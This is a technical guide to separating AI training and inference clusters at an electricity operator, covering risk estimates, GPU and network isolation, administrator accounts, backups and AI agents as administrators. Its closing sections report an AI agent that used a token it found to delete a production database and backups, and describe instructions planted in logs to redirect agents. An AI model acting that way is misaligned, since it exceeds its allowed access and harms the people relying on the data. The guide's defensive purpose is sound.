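| Separated | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.01 |
| Separated, common identity provider | 11.8% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 1.22 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from keeping training break-ins from spreading to inference. Training is the easiest part to break into and losing it does the least damage, but in the shared system a break-in there leads straight to inference, where the damage is greater. The common identity provider adds only about a fifth to the average loss, but it more than triples the chance of losing both environments in the same year.

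"Separated" here means that no path remains, including the one through the weights. If one in ten training break-ins still reached inference, the expected loss would be about 1.22, the same as with the common identity provider.

The ranking of the designs also stays the same even if the guesses are quite far off. With a 5 percent chance of entry through training instead of 10, the shared system loses 1.93 units a year and the separated one 0.91. The saving from separation changes more, falling from about 2 units to 1. If the operator cares only about average loss, that saving is the most it should pay each year for separation, including the cost of idle accelerators.

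### When it only prevents total loss

Separation doesn't always lower the expected loss. Suppose one control plane runs three services worth 10 units each and has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 units a year. If the company replaces it with three planes, one for each service, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach, the expected loss is 3 × 0.05 × 10, which is still 1.5 units.

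Losses are now smaller but more frequent. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year rises from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, which is about once in seven years instead of once in twenty. The chance of losing all three services in the same year falls from 5 percent to 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. In Taipale and Lainio's model, too, the expected damage from the domains' central issuers is the same however the company divides its services, provided each issuer is equally likely to be compromised.

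In the operator's case, most of the entrances already existed, and separation limited where each one led. With the three planes, each new plane added an entrance as likely to be breached as the old one. If the original 5 percent had come equally from three teams' laptops, and each team had kept access only to its own plane, each plane's chance of being breached would have been about 1.7 percent and the expected loss 0.5 units. A designer should therefore check whether a proposed separation divides the existing entrances or duplicates them, as a second copy of a badly patched console would.

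The expected loss also changes if losses don't simply add up. A control room can work around one missing model more easily than three. If losing all three services at once cost 60 units instead of 30, the expected loss would be 3.0 with a single plane and still about 1.5 with three. But if the company needs all three services to do anything useful, any breach costs the full 30 units, and three planes raise the expected loss from 1.5 to 4.28.

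### Why independence usually fails

The 0.0125 percent chance of losing everything is the weakest figure in these calculations, because it depends heavily on the assumption that a breach of one plane makes a breach of the next no more likely. The average loss of 1.5 units doesn't need that assumption, as long as each plane's own chance of a breach stays at 5 percent and the losses add up.

Reliability engineers have long studied the same problem in safety equipment. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, distinguishes the root cause of a single item's failure from the coupling factor that explains why several items failed. These factors include the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Three control planes that one team built from one template share nearly all of them. A faulty update, a new flaw in Kubernetes or an administrator who uses one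 password everywhere would affect all three at once.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor, the share of an item's failures that come from a cause common to all the items. Rausand describes a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that gives values from 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic units of safety systems, and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the devices that carry out the action. Applied to the three planes, these values change the result considerably:

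| Share of breaches with a common cause | Chance of losing all three planes in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.0125% |
| 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 0.51% |

At 10 percent, total loss is about 40 times as likely as under independence, but a tenth as likely as with a single plane. The model is crude because a common cause in it always hits every item, never just two of three.

The real share is probably higher for break-ins than for worn sensors, because an intruder who breaks into one plane will try the same password and the same flaw on the next. No one has published a beta factor for AI control planes. If half of all breaches had a common cause, the chance of losing all three planes would be about 2.5 percent a year, only half the risk with a single plane.

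Under NERC's definition of critical systems, electricity companies must ignore redundancy in the affected equipment, so they can't call a system harmless because a spare exists. A designer can be equally cautious about separated planes by assuming that one event can compromise all of them unless someone can name what would stop it. The designer can then add each remaining coupling factor to the map as a separate component, with its own probability and arrows to every plane it affects, like the common identity provider in the operator's calculation.

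## Choosing how strong each boundary must be

Every arrow from training to inference on the electricity operator's map marks a place for a boundary, which can be anything from an access rule inside the cluster to a second building. Stronger boundaries leave training and inference sharing less and usually cost more, but not all boundaries can be ranked by strength. The operator can separate the control software and share the hardware, or separate the hardware and share the control software, and each choice stops different attacks.

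### From namespaces to separate sites

A namespace is a named part of a Kubernetes cluster with its own access rules and quotas. The operator could put retraining in one and the live models in another. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, this uses negligible computing power. With correct rules and quotas, this separation stops a researcher from deleting the fault detector by mistake and a runaway script from filling the cluster with pods.

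Both namespaces still share an API server, a name server and, by default, the same machines. Some settings, such as storage classes, apply to the whole cluster, so a mistake in one affects both namespaces. Pods in different namespaces can also connect to each other unless a network policy blocks it, and these policies have no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't support them.

Containers on one machine share its kernel too. In September 2024 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to accelerators. A container could use the flaw to gain root access to the host. Kapadia, writing for the infrastructure vendor Armada, reports that it affected over a third of environments with accelerators. Namespace rules don't help, because the attack makes no requests to the API server.

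The operator can reserve some machines in the cluster for inference and keep training pods off them. An intruder who breaks out of a retraining container then lands on a machine with no live model. But that machine's kubelet still has permissions on the shared API server. The Kubernetes project warns that a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions, or those of other pods on the machine, to reach the rest of the cluster. The intruder at Hugging Face did this with the storage driver's permissions.

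Virtual control planes have the opposite strengths. Each side gets its own API server and database, which run as programs on a host cluster, so a bad cluster-wide setting affects only one side. But the two sides still share worker machines and their kernels, and anyone who controls the host cluster controls both sides.

Andrew Martin, who runs the security company ControlPlane, considers full separation inside one cluster very difficult. In KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026), he says that nodes don't belong to namespaces and that access rules are easy to get wrong. His company built formal models to check those rules. *Kubernetes multi-tenant governance* similarly warns against treating anything that a whole cluster shares as a boundary, citing IngressNightmare, a 2025 flaw in the ingress-nginx gateway.

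Separate clusters each have their own API server, scheduler, secrets and name server. A failed upgrade then disables only one cluster, and an administrator credential stolen from the training cluster doesn't give access to the other, provided no shared tool holds credentials for both. If the clusters run in virtual machines on the same hardware, they still share a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

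A cluster is easy to create but takes continuing work to run. *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy*, by the technology consultancy WWT, lists what each additional cluster requires: another control plane, upgrade cycle, set of policies, monitoring target and backup. Cisco's *Secure AI Factory Case Study* (2026) describes a lab installation with two clusters, one for an application and one for the models that screen its traffic. Each cluster has three control-plane servers, so six of the installation's ten servers do no AI work. This overhead is proportionally smaller in larger installations. If the operator's 100 accelerators sit in 25 servers, a second cluster adds three control-plane servers to the existing 28, or about 11 percent, and the new servers need no accelerators.

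In Cisco's installation, one controller still manages the switches for both clusters, and their networks lead into a single routing domain. When Cisco published the study, the outer firewall was in the rack but not configured, and engineers hadn't tested whether the internal network rules would stop lateral movement.

In a public cloud, the operator can give each side its own account, which separates the clusters and the storage, networks, keys and machine identities around them. A cloud credential stolen from a training machine then has no rights in the inference account unless someone has granted them. Martin values separate accounts mainly for recovery, because a company that keeps its whole setup as code can discard a compromised account and rebuild in a new one. But the operator has to duplicate its networks and logging, and both accounts still depend on the provider's control plane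 and on the account that owns them. In a company's own machine room, the nearest equivalent is a separate virtualisation manager and storage system for each side.

Separate physical machines don't share a kernel, hypervisor or accelerator driver, so researchers can install a newly released driver without affecting the live models. The machines may still share switches, storage, power and the network that connects their BMCs. The largest drawback of physical separation is usually that it makes spare capacity harder to move from one side to the other.

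A second site protects against fire, a long power cut and anyone with a key to the server room. It doesn't help if the deployment pipeline sends a faulty release to both places or if one stolen administrator account works at both. The operator also pays for another building and, unless the sites are air-gapped, for the link between them.

### What accelerators and their networks add

Several programs can share one accelerator by taking turns (time-slicing) or by running at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. According to NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, both methods put the programs in a single execution context, which limits isolation. Under time-slicing, a program that runs out of memory may disrupt the others. That risk is acceptable when researchers share an accelerator for experiments, but not when an experiment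 shares one with the live fault detector.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides a chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own share of the hardware. This division is much firmer, but information still leaks across it. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program wait until its earlier memory operations have finished. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers in one partition changed the timing of some memory reads in others. An attacker could therefore tell when a neighbour started new work on the chip, and in language models that pattern correlates with sensitive information.

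Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found another leak in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and an accelerator in one module. The partitions share a pool of counters that track which memory the accelerator uses most. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could signal to each other through the counters at about 8,500 bits a second. A spy could also use delays in the shared driver to estimate the length of a neighbour's prompt, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). NVIDIA replied that the leakage was coarse and not a security issue.

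At 8,500 bits a second, copying a 10-gigabyte model would take about 109 days, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take a thirtieth of a second. The attacker must also control a program in each partition for the signalling to work. NVIDIA's view is reasonable for the electricity operator, because almost nobody would be interested in its prompt lengths, but less reasonable for a cloud that rents partitions to strangers. A better reason for the operator not to mix training and inference on one chip is that containers in different partitions use the same driver, so a faulty driver update affects both.

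Giving each side whole chips in the same server leaves a smaller problem. *NVBleed* (2025) reports leakage over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators, even between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Assigning whole servers is therefore safer than assigning whole chips.

Introl's *Multi-tenant GPU security* warns that if an accelerator's memory isn't properly cleared when a program ends, the next user may be able to recover the data left there. For the operator, that data could include weights or questions from the control room.

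Large training jobs need a special network that lets machines read each other's memory directly. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), this network commonly uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) because ordinary network software can't keep up at hundreds of gigabits a second. With RDMA, the two machines' network cards handle the transfer between themselves.

The receiving machine's operating system doesn't handle RDMA transfers, so its firewall doesn't inspect them. A Kubernetes network policy that forbids training pods to contact inference pods may therefore not block RDMA traffic between them. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) notes that the common Ethernet version of RDMA has no built-in encryption. The receiving machine issues a key that controls access to its memory. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) reports that anyone with the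 key and the right address can read or write that memory without further authentication.

Programs that share a network card can also slow each other down without any break-in. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one program send data at 91.5 gigabits a second while another opened 100 connections through the same card. The first program's speed fell to 3.3 gigabits a second, although the link was carrying only about 38 of a possible 100. The new connections had pushed the first program's records out of the card's small internal memory, and the card had to fetch them again for every packet. Many cards can appear as several virtual cards, but these still compete for the same internal memory.

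Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the slowdown by limiting how many connections each user could open. They say their software is meant to contain resource use and is not a security boundary, because the check runs inside the program it restricts, which could tamper with it. Switches are a better place for a security check. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes Bedrock, a system in which programmable switches forward RDMA packets only between registered parties.

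A simpler option is to leave the inference servers off the training network. A model that fits in one server doesn't need fast links to other servers. Cisco's lab servers also had cards for such a network, but its engineers left them unused because they didn't want direct traffic between accelerators in different servers.

### The cost of idle hardware

Whether a company's own machines pay off can depend on how much they sit idle. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared a coding model on a company's own accelerators with a commercial service. When the company shared the accelerators among several uses, the model cost 40.1 percent less than the service in total, including labour. When it reserved them, the model cost 43.8 percent more than the service, or about 2.4 times as much as with sharing. This is an extreme case, because the study followed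 one developer, who couldn't keep four large accelerators busy alone.

The electricity operator's inference needs 60 accelerators for twelve hours a day and 25 for the other twelve. A fixed split has to cover the peak, so it gives 60 to inference and 40 to training. Each night 35 of the inference accelerators are idle, which wastes 35 × 12, or 420, of the day's 2,400 accelerator-hours (17.5 percent).

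The operator could lend those 35 accelerators to training overnight. If wiping takes 20 minutes at each of the two daily handovers, the loss is 35 × 2 × ⅓, or about 23 accelerator-hours a day. This assumes one accelerator per machine. With four per server, inference needs six and a quarter servers at night, which rounds up to seven, so the operator can lend only eight servers with 32 accelerators.

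| Arrangement | Hours lost per day | Hours available for training per day |
|---|---|---|
| One shared pool | 0 | 1,380 |
| Fixed split | 420 | 960 |
| Lending 35 single-accelerator machines | 23 | 1,357 |
| Lending eight four-accelerator servers | 57 | 1,323 |

Idle hours are a loss only if training would have used them. The 40 training accelerators provide 6,720 accelerator-hours a week, and if the weekly retraining fits into that, the fixed split wastes nothing the operator needs. Sharing machines matters more before the operator buys the hardware. If training borrows 35 single-accelerator machines each night, it needs only 24 accelerators of its own to get the 960 accelerator-hours a day that 40 provide under the fixed split. The operator could then buy 84 accelerators instead of 100, as long as training jobs can pause and resume as borrowed machines leave and return.

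If training does need the hours, their price can be compared with the benefit of separation. With the guesses used for the map, complete separation reduces the expected loss from 2.99 to 1.01 units a year, which saves 198,000 euros at 100,000 euros per unit. At an assumed 2 euros per accelerator-hour, the fixed split wastes about 307,000 euros a year, more than separation saves. Lending eight servers wastes about 42,000 euros a year.

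Lending also brings back some of the risk. For each server, a lending service has to stop the work, erase the disks and accelerator memory, restart the server from a clean image and add it to the other cluster. This service needs control of the servers on both sides, probably through their BMCs, so it is a shared dependency like the common identity provider. An intruder in the service could skip the morning wipe and return a server to inference that still runs the intruder's code. If the service fails overnight, the control room starts the day with 28 accelerators instead of 60.

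If someone breaches the lending service in 1 percent of years and can then reach both environments, the expected loss rises by about 0.21 units, or 21,000 euros. Together with the lost hours, lending then costs about 63,000 euros a year, still well below the 198,000 euros that separation saves. If one in ten intruders in training could survive the wipe, for example by hiding in firmware, the expected loss would rise by roughly another 0.2 units. The wipe therefore has to check firmware as well as reinstall the operating system.

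The handover must change several things together. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* attributes most production failures in shared accelerator systems to mismatches between the layers that control networking, scheduling and virtualisation. For example, a server could rejoin the inference cluster in the morning while its fast network card still belongs to the training network. The operator can avoid this by running only single-server training jobs on the lent servers and leaving their fast network ports disconnected.

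It can also limit what the lending service controls. The service needs access to only eight servers, and each cluster can run its own check on a returning server before admitting it. If the fault detector and the demand forecast run on the seven servers that never leave inference, an intruder in the lending service can't reach them directly, and a failed handover slows down only the assistant.

Splitting up a pool of accelerators can reduce the number needed. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) studied an hour of peak traffic at Microsoft and found that sorting requests by input length into three partitions roughly halved the number of accelerators required. Short requests no longer waited behind long ones, and servers could process many more short requests at once. The partition for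 long requests handled less than 9 percent of the traffic but used over 60 percent of the accelerators, which made a long request about 26 times as expensive as a short one.

Those partitions exist to save money, and the study doesn't test whether they would stop an intruder. St. Amant and colleagues also warn that if partitions are too narrow, accelerators stand idle waiting for enough similar requests. They give no minimum size, but small pools cost more because each needs its own spares. If the operator keeps two spare accelerators per pool in case of breakdowns, a single inference pool of 60 needs two, a thirtieth of its capacity. Splitting it into three pools, one for each model, raises that to six, or a tenth. Microsoft can easily fill three partitions, but the operator probably shouldn't divide its inference servers any further.

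### Distrusting the control plane instead

Another approach keeps one control plane but removes its access to the contents of the workloads it manages. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, based on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA accelerators from the H100 onwards can protect their own memory in a similar way.

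In the default version of C8s, every pod starts in its own protected virtual machine. The processor computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the software the machine starts with and signs a report containing it, a proof called attestation. A certificate service compares the digest with a list of approved ones and, if it matches, gives the pod a certificate that lasts a few hours. The pod needs this certificate to get the key to the model's weights, which it decrypts inside protected memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), also puts the proof before the key.

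The pod downloads its main program after the processor has taken the fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't cover that program. C8s closes this gap with a rule, built into the starting software, that allows only listed programs or programs signed with a particular key. The pod rejects any other program, even if the control plane requests it.

Asad and colleagues claim that a hostile control plane can then only deny service, by refusing to start pods, shutting them down or disrupting how they find each other. They say it can't read the weights or requests, start an unapproved program or obtain a certificate. All three work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, and they base these claims on the design rather than on attempts to break into a running system.

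The claim holds only if the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the servers are trustworthy. Researchers with physical access have broken this kind of protection by attaching equipment to the memory. The design doesn't prevent timing leaks, such as those between partitions of one chip, or attacks that exploit a bug in the approved program. Bartock and colleagues add that the platform must be patched and its configuration verified.

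Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a broader description of the powers that a cloud provider's control plane usually keeps. The control plane can shut down, copy or reconfigure services, including their security policies. C8s tries to remove the power over policies by enforcing them inside protected machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* does not analyse the links between accelerators, so a model too large for one accelerator needs separate protection for the traffic on those links.

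Some of the trust moves to the certificate service and to whoever maintains the approved list. An intruder who obtains the service's signing key can impersonate approved pods. If someone poisons the fault detector in training and staff approve it, C8s protects the poisoned version as it would a sound one. A hostile control plane could probably also start an old version that nobody has removed from the list.

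The certificate service's signing key is held only in the protected memory of its running copies, so it is lost if they all stop at once. Staff then have to verify a new service by hand and issue new certificates. If the service runs as ordinary pods in a cluster, a hostile control plane could deliberately cause this denial of service.

Confidential computing also limits how accelerators can be shared. A protected accelerator, or a partition of one, belongs to a single virtual machine while that machine runs. Each pod also needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory. C8s can instead protect a whole server, which lets its pods share accelerators. But those pods also share a kernel, so training and inference would still need separate servers.

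Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a company that wants to keep valuable weights secret from a cloud provider or its own administrators. The electricity operator worries more about a corrupted fault detector or the loss of all three models at once. With a single control plane, one stolen administrator credential could still shut down both training and inference, even if the chips protect their memory well.

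### The operator's decision

The operator chooses two clusters on separate servers in its own machine room and lends eight of the inference servers to training at night. The table matches each danger with the least expensive boundary that deals with it, provided no shared password or tool lets someone bypass that boundary.

| Danger | Boundary needed | Main cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's mistaken command or runaway job | Namespaces with access rules and quotas | Writing and checking the rules | Yes, inside each cluster |
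| A failed cluster upgrade or a stolen cluster administrator credential | Separate clusters | Three more servers and a second set of upgrades, policies and backups | Yes |
| A stolen cloud credential | Separate cloud accounts | Duplicate networks and logging | Only if the models move to a cloud |
| An escape from a container or a faulty accelerator driver | Separate physical servers | 420 accelerator-hours a day, or 57 with lending | Yes, with lending |
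| An intruder on the fast training network | No connection between that network and inference | Lent servers can run only jobs that fit in one server | Yes |
| A fire or a long power cut | Separate sites | A second building and no overnight lending | No, because the models only advise and staff can work without them |
| A cloud provider or administrator who reads the weights | Confidential computing | Suitable accelerators, extra memory and a certificate service | Not while the models stay in the operator's own machine room |

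## Separating administrators, identities and management tools

The electricity operator now has two clusters on separate servers, but the same four administrators run both. Each administrator has one account that works in both clusters and uses it from the laptop they read email on. One deployment pipeline installs software on both clusters, and the BMCs of all the servers share a network. An intruder who takes over any of these can get from training to inference without attacking the boundary between the clusters.

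*Security architecture anti-patterns*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the "management bypass", in which a company builds several layers of network defence for ordinary traffic but connects the management interfaces of every layer to a single switch. This makes the management network the easiest way in. The NCSC recommends giving management the same layers, with different credentials and a separate entry server for each part of the system.

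Administrators must be able to reach everything to repair it, but no single account, key or tool needs to reach both environments.

### Accounts, workstations and approvals

Companies have long sorted administrators into tiers according to the damage their accounts could do. DWP, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, has four, from accounts that could control the whole organisation down to those that can only do jobs such as resetting passwords. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts identity systems at the top, because an intruder who controls them can often control everything else indirectly. (Microsoft reserves the term "control plane" for this top level.)

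Administrative tiers stop someone who resets passwords from taking over the identity system, but they don't separate training from inference, because the administrators of both clusters belong to the same tier. The operator also has to divide that tier by environment.

Each administrator has an office account, a training account and an inference account. The training accounts stay in the company's ordinary identity provider. The inference accounts are in a small second directory, the only login system that the inference cluster accepts. If an administrator logs in to a training server that an intruder controls, the intruder may capture the password or take over the session, but neither works on the inference cluster.

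The second directory must not copy its accounts from the first, and nobody should be able to reset an inference password through office email. On the earlier estimates, a common identity provider adds about 21,000 euros to the expected yearly loss, so a second directory is worth at most that much a year on average. The operator may reasonably pay more to reduce the chance of losing both environments in the same year.

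Separate accounts help little if an administrator uses them all on one infected laptop. NCSC regards any device that browses the web or reads outside email as untrusted. Many companies make administrators connect through a bastion host, a guarded server that records what they do. NCSC warns that this can't make an untrusted laptop safe. Malware on the laptop can hijack the session after the administrator logs in, even with two-factor login.

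The operator therefore buys dedicated workstations that have no email or web browsing, a restriction that Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* acknowledges is inconvenient. Administrators manage inference directly from these workstations. To manage training, they open a remote session on another machine, so a malicious page in a researcher's notebook runs there instead of on the workstation. They also create the new accounts on the workstations, because *Phase 1*, a Microsoft guide to securing identity systems, warns that an account is exposed to the machine used to create it. DWP limits the cost by requiring dedicated workstations only for its top two tiers.

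Administrators don't need their full rights all week. If an administrator needs inference rights for four hours a week, and the system grants them only on request, those rights exist for 2.4 percent of the week. A thief with the password could make the same request, so each request should also require a hardware key and an open repair ticket. Time limits protect less against malware on the administrator's workstation, because the malware can wait for the next grant.

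A second person should have to approve the most damaging actions. CISA's advice after the attack on Stryker also covers scripts, applications, configurations and changes to administrators' roles. Role changes need approval because an intruder who controls one administrator's account could otherwise create a second and use it to approve their own actions. The attackers at Stryker created an account with the highest rights, according to a news report republished by Fixed Intel, and they claim to have wiped nearly 80,000 devices.

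The operator's shift leader in the control room has to approve any request to delete weights, wipe a server, change access rules or switch off logging. A shift leader is on duty at all hours and has no rights in either cluster, and no cluster administrator can change the shift leader's account. Each request describes its effect in plain words, because a shift leader can't be expected to judge a line of code. An administrator can restart a model server without approval.

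The software that carries out an action must also enforce the rules on it, or a script can get around them. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a production database at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard kept deleted storage for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the company's programming interface, which the agent used, deleted storage immediately.

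### Identities and keys for programs

A pod's token identifies its issuer (the cluster that signed it), the program it belongs to and the services that should accept it. Each cluster signs with its own key, so a token from the training cluster isn't automatically valid in the inference cluster. However, some installation tools give every cluster the same issuer name by default, so the operator should choose different names.

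The separation fails if a service accepts tokens from both clusters without telling them apart. Suppose the live model store admits any program called "model-server". A researcher who can create pods in the training cluster could give one that name and read the live weights. The store has to check the issuer as well as the name, and refuse tokens meant for other services. Training and inference each need their own trust domain, which is a group of programs whose identities one authority guarantees. Martin similarly warns in his KubeFM interview that identities can leak between trust domains if a company hasn't worked out where its programs need to cross from one to another.

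Certificates can cause the same problem. If one company authority signs certificates for both clusters, and the inference services accept any certificate from that authority, a training pod can connect to them as though it belonged to the inference cluster.

Passwords and keys should be kept in the secret store of the environment they open. The training secret store can hold the key to past measurements, but not the key to the live model store, even if that would be convenient for a researcher's script. The secret stores for the training and live environments also need different administrators and master keys, since anyone with a shared master key could decrypt both.

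Signing keys need the most protection. The intruder at Hugging Face could issue its own valid tokens with a stolen signing key. A hardware security module prevents such theft because it signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder with access to the module can still request signatures, but only until someone cuts off that access. Training and inference should have separate keys for signing tokens, certificates and program packages. Models need a different signing arrangement because they have to move between training and inference.

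A deployment pipeline usually holds an administrator credential for every cluster in which it installs software, so the operator builds separate pipelines for training and inference, each with a credential for only its own cluster. For inference, the operator could also use a program such as the open-source tool Flux, which runs inside the cluster and fetches the cluster's configuration from a code repository, so that no outside tool needs the cluster's credentials. But whoever can change the repository controls the cluster, so inference needs its own repository, where researchers can propose changes but not approve them.

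### The hardware management network

A BMC runs beneath the operating system, so rules in the cluster or the server's firewall don't restrict it. It can operate even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023).

Suppose an intruder has become root on a training server. Many servers give the operating system a direct connection to their own BMC. The intruder uses this connection to take over the BMC through a flaw or a default password. From there they contact the BMC of an inference server over the management network, bypassing the boundary between the clusters, and break into it in the same way. They then restart the inference server from their own disk image, which lets them alter its firmware or read any unencrypted weights on its disks.

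Such flaws are not rare. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and ways to get from a BMC into the server it controls. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Attackers have also exploited a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to bypass the login, as Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* reports.

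The operator has 31 servers, including three control-plane servers for each cluster. On one flat management network, each BMC can contact the other 30, which creates 930 routes (31 × 30) from one BMC to another, none of which administrators need.

| Management network | Routes between BMCs |
|---|---|
| One flat network | 930 |
| Three networks: 13 training servers, 10 that never leave inference, 8 that inference lends | 302 |
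| Three networks whose switches block traffic between BMCs | 0 |

The lent servers have their own network because they run researchers' code at night and the lending service has to reach their BMCs. Each network has its own entry server, and every BMC has a different password. Where the hardware allows it, the operator also turns off the connection between the operating system and the BMC. If the three networks run through the same switches, whoever administers those switches can rejoin the networks, so changes to the switches also need the shift leader's approval.

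### Backups and monitoring

The database deleted at Railway belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted every volume-level backup. These backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and it later recovered the database. It also keeps disaster backups at another site.

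An account that can delete the original shouldn't be able to delete the backup. The operator therefore keeps its backups in a separate storage system, whose administrator has no rights in either cluster. Each cluster can add copies there but can't overwrite or delete them, and the storage system blocks all deletions for 30 days. Forty-eight hours would be too short, because an intruder who deleted everything on Friday evening would only have to stay unnoticed until Sunday evening. The operator keeps old versions of the fault detector for a year in case someone has secretly altered it.

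The backup system holds no credentials for the clusters, so an intruder who breaks into it can't overwrite the clusters. To restore a cluster's data, that cluster's own administrators fetch the copy from the backup system.

Monitoring can't simply be divided in two, because defenders have to compare events on both sides. A strange login in training may mean little until someone notices an odd request in inference an hour later. But on the operator's original map, the monitoring agents ran as root and could take over the cluster. The operator can keep the common view without giving the monitoring system any right to issue commands:

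1. A program on each server reads the logs, using an account that can do nothing else.
2. It sends them to a collector in the same environment. Monitoring tools that work by contacting each server run there too, so nothing outside has to connect inwards.
3. The collector removes any passwords it recognises and forwards the rest to a central log store. The firewall lets the collector open connections to the store, but not the reverse.
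4. The store accepts new entries but doesn't let a collector change old ones, so an intruder can't erase evidence that has already left the server.
5. Analysts search the store with accounts that have no rights in either cluster.

Updates and settings for the log readers and collectors have to come from each environment's own pipeline. If they came from the central store, anyone who controlled it could replace a log reader with a program that runs commands.

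Messages still travel in both directions, because the store has to confirm what it receives, and a malicious confirmation could exploit a flaw in the collector. Only a data diode rules this out. An intruder in the store could also read the logs of both environments, so the secrecy of those logs still depends on a shared system.

The main disadvantage is that analysts can't act on what they find. Many commercial security tools let a central team run scripts on a server or disconnect it, which saves time during an attack but gives the same powers to an intruder who compromises the tool. The operator could install a separate copy of such a tool in each environment and send alerts from both copies to the central store.

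### Break-glass access

Break-glass access gives administrators another way in when the normal login system fails or an intruder controls it. *Phase 1* calls for at least two emergency accounts. Martin prefers to raise an administrator's rights temporarily through a central identity provider, so that there is no permanent emergency password to steal. That works for most emergencies, but not when the identity provider is down.

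Emergency accounts can create an unnoticed link between environments. They often have unlimited rights, no expiry date and exemptions from the usual login rules so that they work in any crisis, and staff seldom check them. Using one emergency account for both clusters would undo the separation. So would storing the passwords for two separate accounts in one password manager, or forgetting to close an emergency network route opened during an outage.

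The operator creates two emergency accounts for each cluster. Each account works in only one cluster and requires a hardware key. The keys for training are in an office safe, and those for inference are in the control room, where the shift leader signs them out. Any use sets off an alarm that doesn't depend on the normal login system. Emergency network routes close automatically after a day.

Afterwards, Martin's rule is to rebuild every component that anyone touched, first copying its memory and disks for investigators. Rebuilding also removes changes that staff made in a hurry and didn't record. The operator replaces the hardware key too, and its administrators practise using the accounts twice a year. They usually have time to fetch a key from a safe, because model servers that are already running can continue without the login system until their own credentials expire.

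### AI agents as administrators

AI agents now do some system administration, such as diagnosing faults, restarting services and changing settings. Boris Tane, a software developer who has founded a company to build such agents, argues that they should respond to alarms first and call a person only when they get stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares using agents this way to automating a control system with perhaps the most complex software people have ever built.

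An agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who started it. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported after a disruption at AWS in December 2025 that AWS had given AI tools the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon denies that AI caused the disruption and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It adds that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts, permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

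An agent can also use credentials it comes across. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one environment. Without being told to, the agent deleted a database as a step towards fixing something else. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design made it easiest to create a token with more access than the work required.

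The operator gives each AI agent its own identity and no access to engineers' files. Logs then show what the agent did, and staff can withdraw its rights without locking out a person. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) points out that some agents can create sub-agents. These shouldn't receive any rights that the agent that created them lacks.

Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders. An agent with rights in both environments reconnects them, even if it uses a different credential in each. Agents read logs, tickets and error messages, so an intruder in the training environment could write an instruction into a log. An agent that followed it would act in the inference environment with valid credentials. The operator therefore needs a separate agent for each environment. A third agent could read the central log store and look for patterns across both, but it should report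 to a person, because if it could give orders to the other two, it would effectively have their rights.

ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with international partners, puts privileges first among the risks it discusses. A passage quoted under that title on the Privacy Guides forum advises never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out an agent that administers the live fault detector. The operator lets its training agent restart failed jobs and clear temporary files, but the inference agent can only diagnose problems and propose repairs.

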